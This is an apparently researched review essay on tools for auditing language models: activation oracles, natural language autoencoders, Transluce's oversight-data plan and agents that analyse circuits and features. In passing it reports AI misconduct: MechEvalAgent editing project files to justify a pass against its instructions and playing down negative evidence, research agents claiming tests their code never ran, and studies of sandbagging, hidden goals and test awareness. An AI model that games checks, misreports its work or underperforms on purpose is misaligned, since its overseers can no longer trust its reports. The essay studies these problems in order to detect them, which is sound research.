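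The scoring is a separate problem, because every model in AuditBench has a planted fault and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. A developer deciding on a release can't tell from the scores how often an agent would report a fault in a sound model, or how much to trust it when it finds nothing. Treutlein and colleagues included harmless models, but only two.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) supports measuring progress in auditing with scores of this kind. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which one cannot compare numerically with the old ones. For auditing, the worry would be that researchers can only plant faults they have already thought of. But without a score, researchers would have struggled to notice that several plausible tools made the agent worse.

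Researchers can also study faults that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to see what causes it. They then asked agents to predict how these edits would change the model's answer. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted no better than agents that only read the transcript. This task differs from finding a hidden goal, so the result does not contradict the successes on planted faults, but it gives no evidence that those successes extend to faults that nobody planted.

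## Late 2024 to 2026: models trained to read another model's activations

The tools that agents used to read activations in these audits are also language models, and most of the work goes into training them. Training on many activations lets them answer questions without running experiments.

Pan and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 with the LatentQA method. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, which reuses their dataset, researchers give the subject model a standing instruction in its system prompt, such as to act like a pirate, and record its activations during the conversation. Another language model, which can see the instruction, answers questions about how the subject model tends to behave. A reader model then learns to give the same answers from the activations.

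Two more designs appeared in December 2025. Activation oracles are a more general version of LatentQA, and Predictive Concept Decoders, from Transluce, put a short list of concepts between the activations and the answer. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a design that needs no questions.

| Design | Input | Output | Training objective | What ties it to the subject model |
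|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Activations and a question | An answer | Match answers from a model that saw the system prompt | The answers depend on an instruction the reader has to infer |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer | Match known answers on several kinds of task | The answers depend on what the subject model processed |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Activations and a question | A list of concepts, then an answer | Predict the subject model's behaviour | The part that answers sees only the list |
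| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A description | Make the description good enough to rebuild the activation | A second model has to recover the activation from the text |

### One activation on its way through an oracle

Anthropic's main example is a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which a player gives hints for a secret word without saying it. If the word is "moon", the procedure goes like this:

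1. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the subject model to give hints about "moon" but never write it, even when a user asks for it directly.
2. They send this model a message and record its activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before it has written any of its reply.
3. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder, the number of the layer the activation came from, and the question "What is the secret word?"
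4. While the oracle processes this prompt, they add the recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the placeholder.
5. The oracle's later layers process the result like any other token, and the oracle writes its answer.

If a is the recorded activation and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder in its first layer, the fourth step is just

h(new) = h + a

This works because the oracle usually starts as a copy of the subject model, so the two represent things in similar ways. Training teaches the oracle to use activations from a middle layer of the subject model when they are inserted into its own first layer.

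The training examples come from three sources. The first is the LatentQA dataset. The second is a set of seven classification tasks that Anthropic rewrote as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. The third is a task in which the oracle receives an activation from somewhere in a text and predicts the words before or after it. This task needs no labeling, so the developers can use as much text as they can process.

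Anthropic tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, and they matched or beat the best earlier method on three. On the fourth, where the model had a secret constraint on its behaviour, prompting the model in ways that made it reveal the secret worked better. One of the successful tests used a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The researchers subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt, gave the oracle the difference instead of an ordinary activation, and asked what it meant.

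In all of these tests, the oracles were trained only on activations from the original model, so they could not have memorised "moon" as the answer for the version with the secret.

An oracle is much easier to use than most tools for studying activations. Researchers have to train a new linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations, for each property they want to detect, but with an oracle they only have to write a new question. They do have to think of the question, though, while an SAE can in principle reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

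### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also avoids this problem. It consists of two modified copies of the subject model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to produce the original activation:

h → z → ĥ

The score is the similarity between h and ĥ. The compressed version is ordinary text, unlike the feature list of an SAE. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, the NLA's text mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line, which suggests the model had already chosen its rhyme.

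The two copies train together by reinforcement learning. At first the descriptions are uninformative and the rebuilt activations are far from the originals. A description that would fit any activation gets a low score because it doesn't give the reconstructor enough information to rebuild the original. The descriptions become more specific over training, although the verbaliser is never given correct descriptions to learn from.

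However, the score rewards text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. Suppose an activation comes from a passage about someone getting dressed, and the verbaliser quotes a sentence about a coat that the passage never mentions. The reconstructor may still get the topic right, in which case the false quotation lowers the score only a little. Anthropic reports errors of this sort, including one in which the NLA's output attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

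Anyone with the text can catch that mistake, but a false claim about the subject model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no text to check it against. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions instead of relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods.

In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with an NLA and no access to the training data found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, against less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. That is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time.

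The computation these methods require also limits their use. An oracle has to generate several tokens to answer one question about an activation, which takes more computation than the subject model needed to produce the activation. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens per activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens for one layer alone. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for long transcripts or for monitoring a model throughout its training.

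### Short lists and self-explanation

In a Predictive Concept Decoder, an encoder turns the subject model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers the question from that list alone. Once the concepts have labels, a person can see what information the decoder had. If the decoder answers that the user is a doctor but nothing on the list relates to medicine, the answer is suspect. An activation oracle provides no such list to check its answers against.

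But the list does not show that the subject model used these concepts. "Medicine" might be on it because the user mentioned a hospital, and the decoder itself might have inferred the profession. Researchers would still need a causal intervention to find out whether the subject model also inferred it.

A month earlier, Transluce's related paper *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that a model trained to explain its own computations does this better than a different model does. This fits the practice of starting an oracle or an NLA as a copy of the subject model.

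Self-explanation fits less well with Steinhardt's hope that outside groups could oversee frontier models without building one. If the best explainer of a model is a copy of that model, an outside group needs the weights and enough money to train and run a model of the same size. Transluce's small neuron explainer avoided this because it worked from text with marked tokens, which any language model can read. Self-explanation also makes it more important to check that the explainer reports honestly, since a model that tends to conceal information would be the starting point for its own explainer. The explainer's training might remove that tendency, but somebody would have to test whether it did.

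### Reading or guessing

An activation reader can give a correct answer without having learned anything about the subject model's reasoning. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues that a user is Irish but has not drawn that conclusion. An activation reader trained to predict where users come from might draw the conclusion itself, and its answer, though true of the user, would misrepresent what the subject model had worked out.

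An oracle that is not shown the subject model's prompt can still recover part of it, because activations contain a lot of information about the prompt. The oracle can then answer the question as any language model would after reading the same words. Training it to predict the text around an activation may encourage this.

This makes some of the most striking results hard to interpret. Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Claude had recognised a safety test without mentioning it:

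| Conversations | Share in which the NLA's text showed signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real use of Claude, from users who had agreed to share data | Less than 1% |

In the coding test, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA rarely reported such suspicion in real conversations, which shows that it does not do so for every activation. But the suspicion could still have come from the verbaliser, which is a copy of Claude and could recognise a contrived scenario from whatever the activation reveals about the prompt. Real conversations look less contrived, so a verbaliser that was only guessing would also report suspicion less often there.

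Researchers can check whether a tool's answers come from the activations or are guesses from the text by comparing it with a baseline that has only the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues made this comparison and found no advantage for agents with activation readers. Researchers can also ask the tool about something the text does not contain.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, took the second approach with the Taboo game. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained 20 versions of it to hide one of five words. Half of the versions were cooperative and gave hints. The others were strict and refused to help the user find the word. For each version, the researchers recorded activations while it wrote five kinds of reply:

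- a hint about the word
- a response to a direct request for the word
- a response to an instruction to think about the word without revealing it
- controlled or uninformative text
- an answer to an unrelated request

When a cooperative model gave hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the exact word 93% of the time. The oracle could have guessed the word from the hints alone, since "leaf" is easy to guess from a hint about something that grows on trees and turns red in autumn. The uninformative text is a better control because it offers very little to guess from. The oracle still recovered the word well from cooperative models writing this text, so it must have been using something other than the visible reply.

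Strict models were harder for the oracle to read. It did best on them when they gave hints or thought about the word, and even when it failed to name the word, the oracle often gave the word an above-chance probability. The unrelated requests tested whether training had left a permanent trace of the word in the model. Detecting such a trace reveals something about the model, but doesn't show that the model was using the word to write its answer.

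Bersia and Gaintseva also trained linear probes, which identified the hidden word almost perfectly in every situation. They caution that a probe might have learned to recognise each model instead of its word, because examples from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data.

### An oracle that learned to miss a word

One might expect an oracle to improve if it trains on the very model that it will later have to read. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this by training oracles on the Taboo models and comparing three kinds. The effect was clearest for cooperative models whose fine-tuning had consisted entirely of Taboo games:

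| The oracle had trained on | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on any Taboo model made the oracle worse, perhaps because the activations were so narrow. Training on a model with the same hidden word made it another 36 percentage points worse. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model could often find "moon" in the "moon" model but tended to miss "leaf" in the "leaf" model.

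Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle when the oracle failed to write it, so the information had reached the oracle. The researchers applied the logit lens to the oracle's layers and found that the word was suppressed as the oracle turned its activations into an answer. They traced the effect to the oracle's middle and later layers by removing parts of its fine-tuning, a few layers at a time.

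A plausible explanation is that the hidden word was present in all the activations the oracle trained on. Because it was the same for every question, it never helped predict the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

All the oracles did worse on strict models, and the differences between them were smaller. The experiment also used only one small model and five words, so the effect may be weaker in oracles with more varied training. Anthropic trains on the original model, which avoids the problem in tests with planted secrets.

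If a frontier model acquired a hidden tendency during its main training, a real audit would have no clean version on which to train the oracle. The tendency might then be present in every training example, as it was when Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned to miss what they were supposed to find.

### A training set made of experiments

All of these readers depend on training examples with good answers. In July 2026, Transluce published *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a plan for producing such examples in very large numbers. The plan is to turn questions about a subject model into short Python programs, run them, and train an oversight model to predict what they print.

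Take the question of when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. Transluce's program for this does the following:

1. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. The subject model does each task twice, once with the words "SAFETY EVAL" in front of it.
3. Another language model rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
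4. The program prints whether the average rating without the label was more than 1.5 points higher, and then prints the description of the tasks.

The order of the last two printouts is important. The oversight model sees the code and the result "True", and has to predict the description that comes next. To do this well, it has to work out which kinds of task make the subject model sandbag. Ordinary next-token prediction thus becomes reasoning from an effect back to its likely cause. In the notation of probability,

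P(task type | gap) ∝ P(gap | task type) × P(task type)

where "gap" means that the difference exceeded 1.5 points.

Transluce's central hypothesis is that any well-defined oversight question can take this form. The programs can change the prompt, alter activations or fine-tune the subject model, then measure its replies or its internal numbers. One program would test whether a model's written reasoning matters by replacing it with reasoning that points to a different answer and checking whether the answer changes. Another would look for training data that causes a behaviour the data doesn't contain.

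The last term in the formula, P(task type), depends on which inputs Transluce chooses to run. Suppose the gap appears for 20% of safety-research tasks and 2% of coding tasks. If the training inputs contain equal numbers of each, about 91% of the cases with a gap will be safety research. If only 1% of the inputs are safety research and the rest are coding, that share falls to about 9%, and a well-trained oversight model will mostly answer "coding". Transluce concedes that an unnatural choice of inputs could produce poor answers.

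Transluce's target is about 100,000 programs. It estimates that at least 10,000 papers on the science of machine learning contain around ten usable experiments each, which a language model can turn into code. With 10,000 inputs per program, this would give about a billion examples and a trillion tokens, comparable to the training data of a language model with tens of billions of parameters. It wants to get there in stages:

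| Stage | Training examples | Size of the oversight model | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10,000 | 1 to 8 billion parameters | Steady improvement on single tasks |
| 2 | About 100,000 | 8 to 30 billion | Training on about 100 tasks helps with each one |
| 3 | 1 to 10 million | 30 to 100 billion | Good results on a task without special training for it |

Two further stages use reinforcement learning for rare behaviours. The oversight model proposes a distribution q over prompts x and replies y, and its reward is the average of

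log p₀(x) + log p(y | x) − log q(x, y) + λJ

The first term favours natural prompts, the second favours replies the subject model would readily give, and the third rewards variety. J is the judge's verdict on whether the reply shows the behaviour, and λ sets its weight.

Transluce illustrates this with an imagined search for prompts that make a model switch languages in the middle of an English answer. The oversight model first asks for a reply half in Spanish. This prompt gets almost no reward, because a switch on request is not spontaneous and the forced reply is improbable. The oversight model does better with questions about foreign proverbs or words that are hard to translate, where another language comes up naturally.

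All of these numbers are targets, and the plan has no results yet. Even if it works, it could take considerable compute. The sandbagging program calls the subject model 40 times. If the average program called it only ten times, a billion examples would require ten billion replies, and some programs also fine-tune the subject model. Since the training data describes one subject model, at least some of this work would have to be repeated for the next model.

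The answers in Transluce's training data come from running code, so they correctly report what each program printed. Transluce argues that the data can therefore never be wrong, but a program may not measure what its name suggests. A model might write shorter and more careful replies when it sees "SAFETY EVAL", and the judge might mistake this for a lack of skill. The program would then print "True" although the model was not sandbagging. Some programs also call the oversight model itself, for example to find texts that activate a direction, so its mistakes could enter the answers it trains on.

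The finished assistant would give the user its program, an explanation of why the program captures the question, and examples to run. The user could then easily check that the examples pass the program's test. People would still have to judge whether the test fits the question, and Transluce's goal for this step is for human raters to find the program and its explanation accurate for most questions.

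### What the scaling curves can measure

For any of this to support the claim that the method improves as fast as subject models grow, researchers need to know how performance changes with scale. They usually fit a scaling law, often of the form

error = c + aN^(−b)

where N is the amount of training data or the size of the model, and a, b and c are constants. The larger b is, the faster the error falls. But the claim is about a race, so one curve is not enough. Researchers also need to measure how much harder the same questions become when the subject model is larger.

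Anthropic's researchers trained oracles on parts of the full training dataset for four subject models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5). On average, the oracles improved with more training tasks, and both the amount and the variety of the data helped.

The test of the larger models was less demanding, however. The secret-word tasks require fine-tuning a subject model to keep a secret, so the comparison across all four models used two simpler evaluations. The open models ranged from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is about 14 times the size of the largest. Each oracle was the same size as its subject model, so the results don't show that a small oracle would still work as the subject model gets larger.

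Transluce has since published three reports on scaling: *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation* on 19 August 2026, *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* a day later, and *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* on 6 November. Their tasks differ in how easy the answers are to check.

Exact string elicitation, finding a prompt that makes a model write a particular text, is the easiest to check. Researchers don't need a judge, because they can run the prompt and compare the output with the target, or calculate the probability the model gives the target. A prediction about fine-tuning takes more work to check, but the result is just as definite, because researchers can fine-tune the model and measure what changed.

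Whether researchers can score an activation oracle's answer depends on the question. They can score it at any scale on questions about the words around an activation or a secret planted in the model, because they already know the answers. They have no known answer to why a trillion-parameter model made a particular decision. A curve fitted to scores on questions with known answers supports a prediction about questions without them only if performance on both improves together.

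Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles show the risk of assuming this. They named the exact word 71% of the time on models that hid other words, but found their own model's word only half as often. Testing them only on models that hid other words would not have revealed this weakness.

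## March 2026: why matching published circuit analyses is weak evidence

Nobody has an answer key for the circuits of an ordinary model, so one way to test an interpretability agent is to check whether it reaches the same explanations that researchers worked out by hand for a few of these circuits. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues ran such a test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent did well, but they found several reasons to think this was weak evidence of its ability.

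*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the best known of these circuits. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to reduce the *name mover* heads' attention to "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

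### Six circuits that people had already explained

Researchers give the agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, one component of an already identified circuit at a time, such as layer 9, head 9, together with 20 example prompts. The agent has to work out what the component does in this task. Its main tools are the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns (how strongly a head attends to each earlier token). In each iteration, it reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and designs experiments to distinguish between them. Its instructions require activation patching, so that the final description does not rest on correlations alone. Once the agent has described every component, Claude groups the descriptions by function, without further experiments.

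| Task | Subject model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give a year later than an earlier one | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the colour of a listed object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
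| Say what is in a labelled box | Llama 7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The researchers ran the analysis of each circuit three times and the grouping five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total and averaged 14.2 calls and 4.5 iterations per component.

GPT-5 acted as the judge. It read one of the agent's descriptions and picked the published description that fitted it best. The simplest score is the share of components for which it picked the right one. The judge also did this for the agent's groups, which gives the cluster accuracy:

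accuracy = (1/m) × Σ (correct components in the group / all components in the group)

Here m is the number of groups the agent made, and the sum runs over those groups. A component is correct if the judge's choice for its group matches the experts' label for that component. Suppose the agent makes one group of four components with three correct, and one group of two with one correct. The score is (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. The overall share of correct components is higher, at 4/6 or 0.667, because cluster accuracy gives the small group as much weight as the large one. A third score measures only whether the agent and the experts put the same components together, without using the descriptions.

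The agent came close to the experts on these scores, though it did not match them consistently. But a one-shot version did about as well. It received results from all the tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen comparison prompts for the patching, and wrote its description immediately.

The test may partly explain this tie. The judge chose between only two to seven published descriptions, so a fairly vague answer could be enough. In the task about years, one group is the four MLPs and the other is the eight heads, so an agent could tell the groups apart by component type alone.

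### When the expert label is the doubtful part

If the agent and the published analysis disagree, the agent may be right. Tigges and colleagues had labelled layer 2, head 6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then measured the head's attention on 150 examples of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label might still fit the task Tigges and colleagues proposed it for, but a judge that treats the label as the truth would penalise an agent for noticing a real irregularity.

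The box task has a similar problem on a larger scale. The prompt lists the contents of several boxes and then asks about one of them. The published analysis labels 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning they look up the right object and copy it to the output. On 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the right object 90% of the time, but 28 of the 40 did so less than half the time. Another head's output pointed to a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of examples. The 40 heads may do the job together, but the label describes many of them poorly as individual heads.

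A label can also be correct but incomplete. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) confirms that the name movers in GPT-2 small copy names, but finds that each also implements many other relations.

### The same answer from different work

One of the agent's investigations shows how much the scores leave out. The agent was studying layer 9, head 9, a name mover, and saw that it attended strongly to the recipient. For example, the head put a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" when Gregory was giving. The agent listed five possible explanations, including that the head favours names near the start of the sentence. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of whoever is not acting, and that this works only for people and not, for instance, companies.

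The judge saw only the final description and had to decide whether it fitted "name mover" better than the other five published labels. A one-shot answer could get the same credit without any of these tests. Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to refine its hypotheses as its key advantage over the one-shot version, but their scoring gives no credit for it. Like MAIA, the earlier agent for vision models, their agent may be most useful on questions that a one-shot system gets wrong, and this evaluation could not identify those questions.

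The scores also don't account for anything the agent claims beyond the published label. The claim that head 9 works only for people could be a discovery or a mistake. Researchers have found other relations in the name movers' parameters, which is a reason to doubt the claim.

### Answers from memory

Claude could have described the indirect-object circuit without running experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the circuit without web access, it named the 2022 paper, explained the method and listed the heads by number. The list included all 16 heads in five of the six groups, plus two wrong ones. GPT-5, the judge, could also reproduce the circuit from memory, but less accurately.

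The agent's work gave little sign that Claude already knew the published analysis. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions did not use the paper's terms, and it did not reproduce the analysis perfectly. The clearest sign was in the one-shot version, which described head 9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Someone looking for copied phrases or suspiciously perfect scores could easily have concluded that Claude was working only from the evidence.

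An agent can also guess well without remembering a paper. Claude did not recognise the box task, but when asked how such a circuit might work, it described heads that link each object to its box, carry this information forward and retrieve it when the box is mentioned again. This is broadly what the published analysis had found. Researchers have analysed only a few simple behaviours in this way, so there are not many plausible answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) left the indirect-object tasks out of its own benchmark because agents might have memorised them.

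### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out how much Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. Whenever a system used a tool on the indirect-object task, it received

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The shuffled result contains the same numbers in a random order, and α sets the amount of noise, from 0 to 1. If Claude were reciting the paper, the noise should make little difference. Claude's accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and then dropped sharply, for both the agent and the one-shot version.

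The agent's instructions always included the number of the head, so it could have given the published answer even when the experimental results were pure noise. It usually did not, so the experiments affected its answers.

The results below 0.7 are harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and divides the rest equally among nine other tokens. At α = 0.6, "Mary" would typically get about 0.33 and some random token about 0.49. A single result like this is misleading. But if the shuffling differs between prompts, the random token changes while the correct name always gets a high value, so a careful analyst could still find the pattern. An analyst who already knew the answer would find it more easily, and the test cannot distinguish careful analysis from prior knowledge.

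Even the drop does not show that memory was unimportant. The agent had instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results. It might have followed them when the results contradicted its memory, but still used its memory to interpret results that agreed with what it remembered. A more direct test would be to renumber the heads within each layer, which would make a memorised list of heads wrong without changing the model's behaviour. Haklay and colleagues also ran the noise test on only one task, the one Claude demonstrably knew.

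### Swapping the weights of two heads

The researchers propose another measure that does not need expert labels. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to (the KQ circuit, for key and query) and another that determines what it writes (the OV circuit, for output and value). For every pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swapped each set separately and ran the model on 40 examples:

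distance = ½ × (change after the KQ swap + change after the OV swap)

The change is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference.

They then used a standard measure, the silhouette score, to see how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its own group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5. If the head is closer to another group than to its own, the score is negative. The score of a grouping is the average over all its heads.

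| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The task about years is missing because all its heads belong to one group, leaving nothing to separate. On the other five, the random groups did worst, and the experts' groups did best except for a tie on colours. The agent again had no consistent lead over the one-shot version. Individual runs varied a lot, and on acronyms the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the experts. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. The measure could therefore help researchers choose between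 several runs when no published analysis exists.

However, the measure only tests the grouping. A system could put the three name movers together, describe them as punctuation detectors and still get a perfect score. The measure can also misjudge pairs of heads. If two heads barely affect the output, swapping them changes little, even if they do different things. If two heads in different layers do the same job, their weights may be suited to different inputs, so swapping them could make them look unrelated. The expert groups' low score on colours might therefore reflect poor groups or a poor measure.

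Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept, and it would take a lot of computation for large circuits. The 64 heads in the box task circuit form 2,016 pairs, and a circuit with ten times as many heads would have about 100 times as many pairs.

The prompt-editing test from Karvonen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, also does not rely on expert accounts. The researchers can check an agent's predictions by running the edits. They also collected open-ended explanations but did not treat them as ground truth. The test is reliable for questions about behaviour, but it does not directly test a description of one attention head.

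### Agents that check the code

Another option is to examine the research process itself. Tan (2025) argued in a November talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that agents could already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck was now reviewing and trusting their work. For example, an agent might claim to have tested the effect of removing a component when its code contained no such test. Another agent's "validation" only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had been given.

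Tan presented an early version of MechEvalAgent, a system that checks such research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe it in full. It takes the plan, the code, the data and the report, and several agents built on Claude Code work through a checklist:

- *Coherence:* whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- *Reproducibility:* whether the code runs, and whether a new agent that has not seen the report gets the same results to within 5%.
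- *Generalisability:* whether the findings hold for another model or for new data.

In a separate post about the project, Bai argues that the record should also include experiments that led nowhere, since they show whether an agent can revise its hypotheses in response to evidence. Comparing final answers leaves out this information.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, ten by replicating known papers and ten by investigating open questions. The other ten were published projects that people had produced. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and people's code had execution errors too.

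In its replication of the indirect-object circuit, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the published hypothesis. But the circuit by itself retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, which means it slightly preferred the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have relied on its memory of existing work. A judge that compared only the conclusions would have counted the replication as a success.

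In another replication, on acronyms, the agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so. It reported 0.66, while the full dataset gave 0.72. The human reviewer missed the shortcut. It was probably not an attempt to exaggerate, since it made the agent's result look worse.

Three of the researchers reviewed the projects with the same checklists, which took them an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures they found, and 51 that they missed. When MechEvalAgent had no access to the code, or was not allowed to run it, agreement fell to about 45%. In one of the 20 failures that only the researchers found, the research agent had presented a neuron's score as an average over several tasks, although it came from translation alone.

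These results are promising, but only one person reviewed each project, so we don't know how often two reviewers would have agreed. Agreement of 80% is also less impressive if most checks are easy to pass. For example, if 27% of the consistency checks fail, an evaluator that passes everything will be right 73% of the time. The reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system.

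### Who evaluates the evaluator?

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also played down negative evidence in unclear cases. Stricter instructions and limits on file access mostly solved these problems. But the agent that repeats an experiment uses the same model as the agent that first ran it, so the two may share blind spots and remember the same papers.

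A wrong explanation can also pass every check if the code appears to support it. Suppose a researcher calls an attention head a previous-token head after testing it on a few similar prompts. Another agent could reproduce the result exactly and still miss that the head behaves differently on other prompts. The generalisability checks might catch this, but they require only one successful example on new data or a new model.

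Scores from simpler evaluators have similar problems. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues showed that the scores language models give to explanations of SAE features do not reliably reflect stable properties of the features. The design of the scoring pipeline also affects the scores. Heap and colleagues had already found that such scores barely distinguish trained models from random ones.

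Tan conceded in his talk that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent". Researchers could borrow from auditing games by planting errors in sound projects, then counting how many the evaluator finds and how many it reports in projects without errors. This would provide the ground truth that human reviewers cannot, at least for the kinds of error researchers think to plant.

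## May to September 2026: agents tested on circuits and feature dictionaries

Three studies from the following months tested agents on material they were less likely to have memorised than a well-known published circuit. In the first, agents explained and searched for features in small Gemma models. In the second, they explained circuits that researchers had built from known programs. In the third, they searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for a given concept.

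### InterpAgent: refining labels and finding features

In May 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando introduced InterpAgent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. Its supervisor agent directs two others. FeatureExplainer improves the explanation of a given feature, and FeatureFinder looks for features when the user has only a topic in mind.

FeatureExplainer starts from a one-shot explanation and then repeats these steps:

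1. A language model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and 12 similar ones that should not.
2. The subject model processes the texts, and the agent records the feature's activations.
3. The agent scores the explanation on seven measures. These include versions of EleutherAI's detection and fuzzing scores, the difference in activation between the two sets of texts, and a language model's rating.
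4. The agent looks at the weakest scores and writes a revised explanation.

At the end, it ranks all the explanations on each measure and prefers the one with the best average rank.

According to the one-shot explanation, one Gemma-2 feature responds to "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology and troubleshooting. Texts written to fit this explanation activated the feature no more than the controls did. In the best revision, the feature responds to informal French in such discussions, a detail the one-shot explanation had missed. Texts written to fit the revision activated the feature 2.53 standard deviations more strongly.

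For the main result, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often a revision ranked above the one-shot explanation, which came from the same backbone:

| Backbone | One-shot explanation ranked first | A revision ranked first | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

They interpret this as a consistent improvement, but four revisions compete against a single one-shot explanation, so a revision would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. The chance figure is lower when the loop stops early (67% with two revisions). Still, with Claude as the backbone, the one-shot explanation and the four revisions each came first for between 17 and 23% of features, roughly what chance would produce.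 Comparing the one-shot explanation directly with the final revision, on texts not used for the revisions, would be much more informative.

The scores are also noisy. For the French feature, the fourth-ranked explanation was worded almost the same as the top-ranked one, but the texts written for it activated the feature slightly less than the controls did. With only 12 texts in each group, the score depends heavily on which sentences the language model happens to write.

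The loop can also detect when a feature may have more than one meaning, an advantage these win rates do not measure. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" did about equally well, and InterpAgent reported that the feature probably has more than one meaning. A one-shot pipeline would have picked one label. The extra work costs about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, or roughly $800 for a dictionary of 131,072 features. It would cost an estimated 12 cents per feature with GPT-5.4, or about $16,000 for the same dictionary.

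FeatureFinder needs groups of prompts, for example in different languages. It records the activation of every feature on every prompt, clusters the prompts by similarity, and tests which features are more active in one group than in the rest. This produces far too many candidates, so a language model screens them. For the Romance languages, the model kept 18 of 2,453 candidates.

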